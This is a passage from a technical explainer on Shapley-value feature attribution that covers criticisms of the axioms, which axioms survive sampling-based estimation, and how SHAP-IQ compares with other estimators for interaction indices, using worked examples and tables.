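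But under additivity, a variable can affect the output and still score 0. The null axiom gives 0 to a variable that does nothing, and readers often assume the reverse, that a variable with a score of 0 does nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. In the game that is worth 1 when exactly one of two words is visible, each word adds 1 if it comes first and removes 1 if it comes second. Both words therefore have a Shapley value of 0, although both affect the game's value.

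Every linear rule that satisfies efficiency and the null condition can give zero to a variable that affects the output. Let c be the value such a rule gives to i in the unanimity game on i and j. In the game u_ij − c·u_i, variable i then gets c − c = 0. But i changes the output by −c on its own and by 1 − c when j is visible, and these cannot both be zero. Averaging the absolute values of the changes would avoid this cancellation, but that rule violates both additivity and efficiency. Each of the two words would get 1, for a total of 2, while the output with both words visible is 0.

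Another criticism is that the axioms don't match what people expect of an explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work by Elizabeth Kumar and others that presents simple models whose exact Shapley values conflict with human intuition. Gevaert and Saeys respond to the same criticism by proposing "functional axioms", which state the desired behaviour for the model's function instead of the game. They then prove which combinations of masking and averaging guarantee that behaviour. This is a better response than trusting the original axioms or dropping them, because it requires the masking to be justified too.

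### Which axioms survive sampling

Exact Shapley values need many model runs, so software usually estimates them from a sample. The simplest method draws some orders of arrival at random and averages what each variable adds. Sun and Sundararajan show that any weighted average over orders satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null condition. The average over a sample of orders is one of these, so its scores always have the correct total and a null variable always gets exactly 0. Additivity also holds exactly if we use the same orders for both models.

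When scores are estimated from random orders of the tokens, symmetry holds only on average. If the model needs all five tokens of "raining cats and dogs", each order assigns the whole output to the last token. With 100 random orders, each token's score typically differs from the correct 0.2 by about 0.04, so interchangeable tokens will usually get different scores.

Sampling error can also look like a conflict between tokens and words. In the running example, the values of the members of {a, b} sum to 1 more than the value of the merged unit. If we estimate the two numbers from separate samples, each estimate needs about 116 orders for this gap to reach twice the standard error of the difference. With far fewer orders, an analyst can't tell the effect of merging from chance.

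Other methods sample masked copies instead of whole orders. Fumagalli and colleagues rewrite the Shapley value as an equal share of the total plus a correction from each partly masked copy:

φ(i) = (v(N) − v(∅))/n + Σ_T w(|T|) · (v(T) − v(∅)) · ([i ∈ T] − |T|/n)

The bracket [i ∈ T] is 1 if i is visible in the copy and 0 otherwise, and the weight w(t) is 1/((n − 1) · C(n − 2, t − 1)). Across all variables, the corrections from one copy add up to 0, so any sample gives the right total. But the null condition now holds only on average. Suppose a model with three variables outputs 1 whenever a is visible, and we sample just once:

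| Sample | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order a, b, c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The copy with a and b visible | 4/3 | 4/3 | −5/3 | 1 |

Variables b and c do not affect the model's output, yet the second method gives them large scores that only more sampling will remove. A correct total is therefore not evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

For interaction indices, the result depends on the index and the sampling method. The Shapley-Taylor index works well with sampled orders because, in each order, the dividend of a set with more than k members goes to the set of the k members that arrive last. The total is therefore exact, and any set with a null member gets 0. For example, in the order a, b, c with k = 2, {b, c} gets all of I(abc) = 6.

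For the Shapley interaction index, an order counts for a set only if the set's members arrive one after another. The estimate must also be divided by the probability that they do. The formula printed by Fumagalli and colleagues omits this division, without which {a, b} would get 14/3 instead of 7. The aggregated index corrects these scores to satisfy interaction efficiency, so its total doesn't reveal errors in them. If we overestimate the interaction of {a, b} by 2, the correction lowers the scores of a and b by 1 each and the total stays at 18.

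With SHAP-IQ, which samples masked copies, the total is exact for the Shapley-Taylor and aggregated indices but not for Faith-Shap. The difference comes from one copy's weights in the scores of all sets of the largest size, which cancel only for the first two indices. Four variables and k = 2 are enough to check this by hand. For a copy with two variables visible, the weights are:

| Index | The visible pair | Each of the four pairs with one visible variable | The masked pair | All six pairs, added |
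|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | −1/5 | 3/10 | −1/5 |

The remaining −1/5 is not a defect of Faith-Shap itself. The index satisfies interaction efficiency, so the copy's weights for the single variables must add up to +1/5 and offset it. A sampler that used the same copies for both sizes would keep the total exact. For Faith-Shap, Fumagalli and colleagues apply SHAP-IQ only to the largest sets, because they had no simple formula in terms of discrete derivatives for the smaller ones. Regression, the usual way to estimate Faith-Shap, imposes the correct total as a constraint.

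In tests on film reviews of 14 words, SHAP-IQ was more accurate than sampling orders of the words for the Shapley-Taylor and Shapley interaction indices, but regression was more accurate for Faith-Shap. On artificial games with 30 variables and 50 AND interactions, SHAP-IQ was the most accurate for all three indices.
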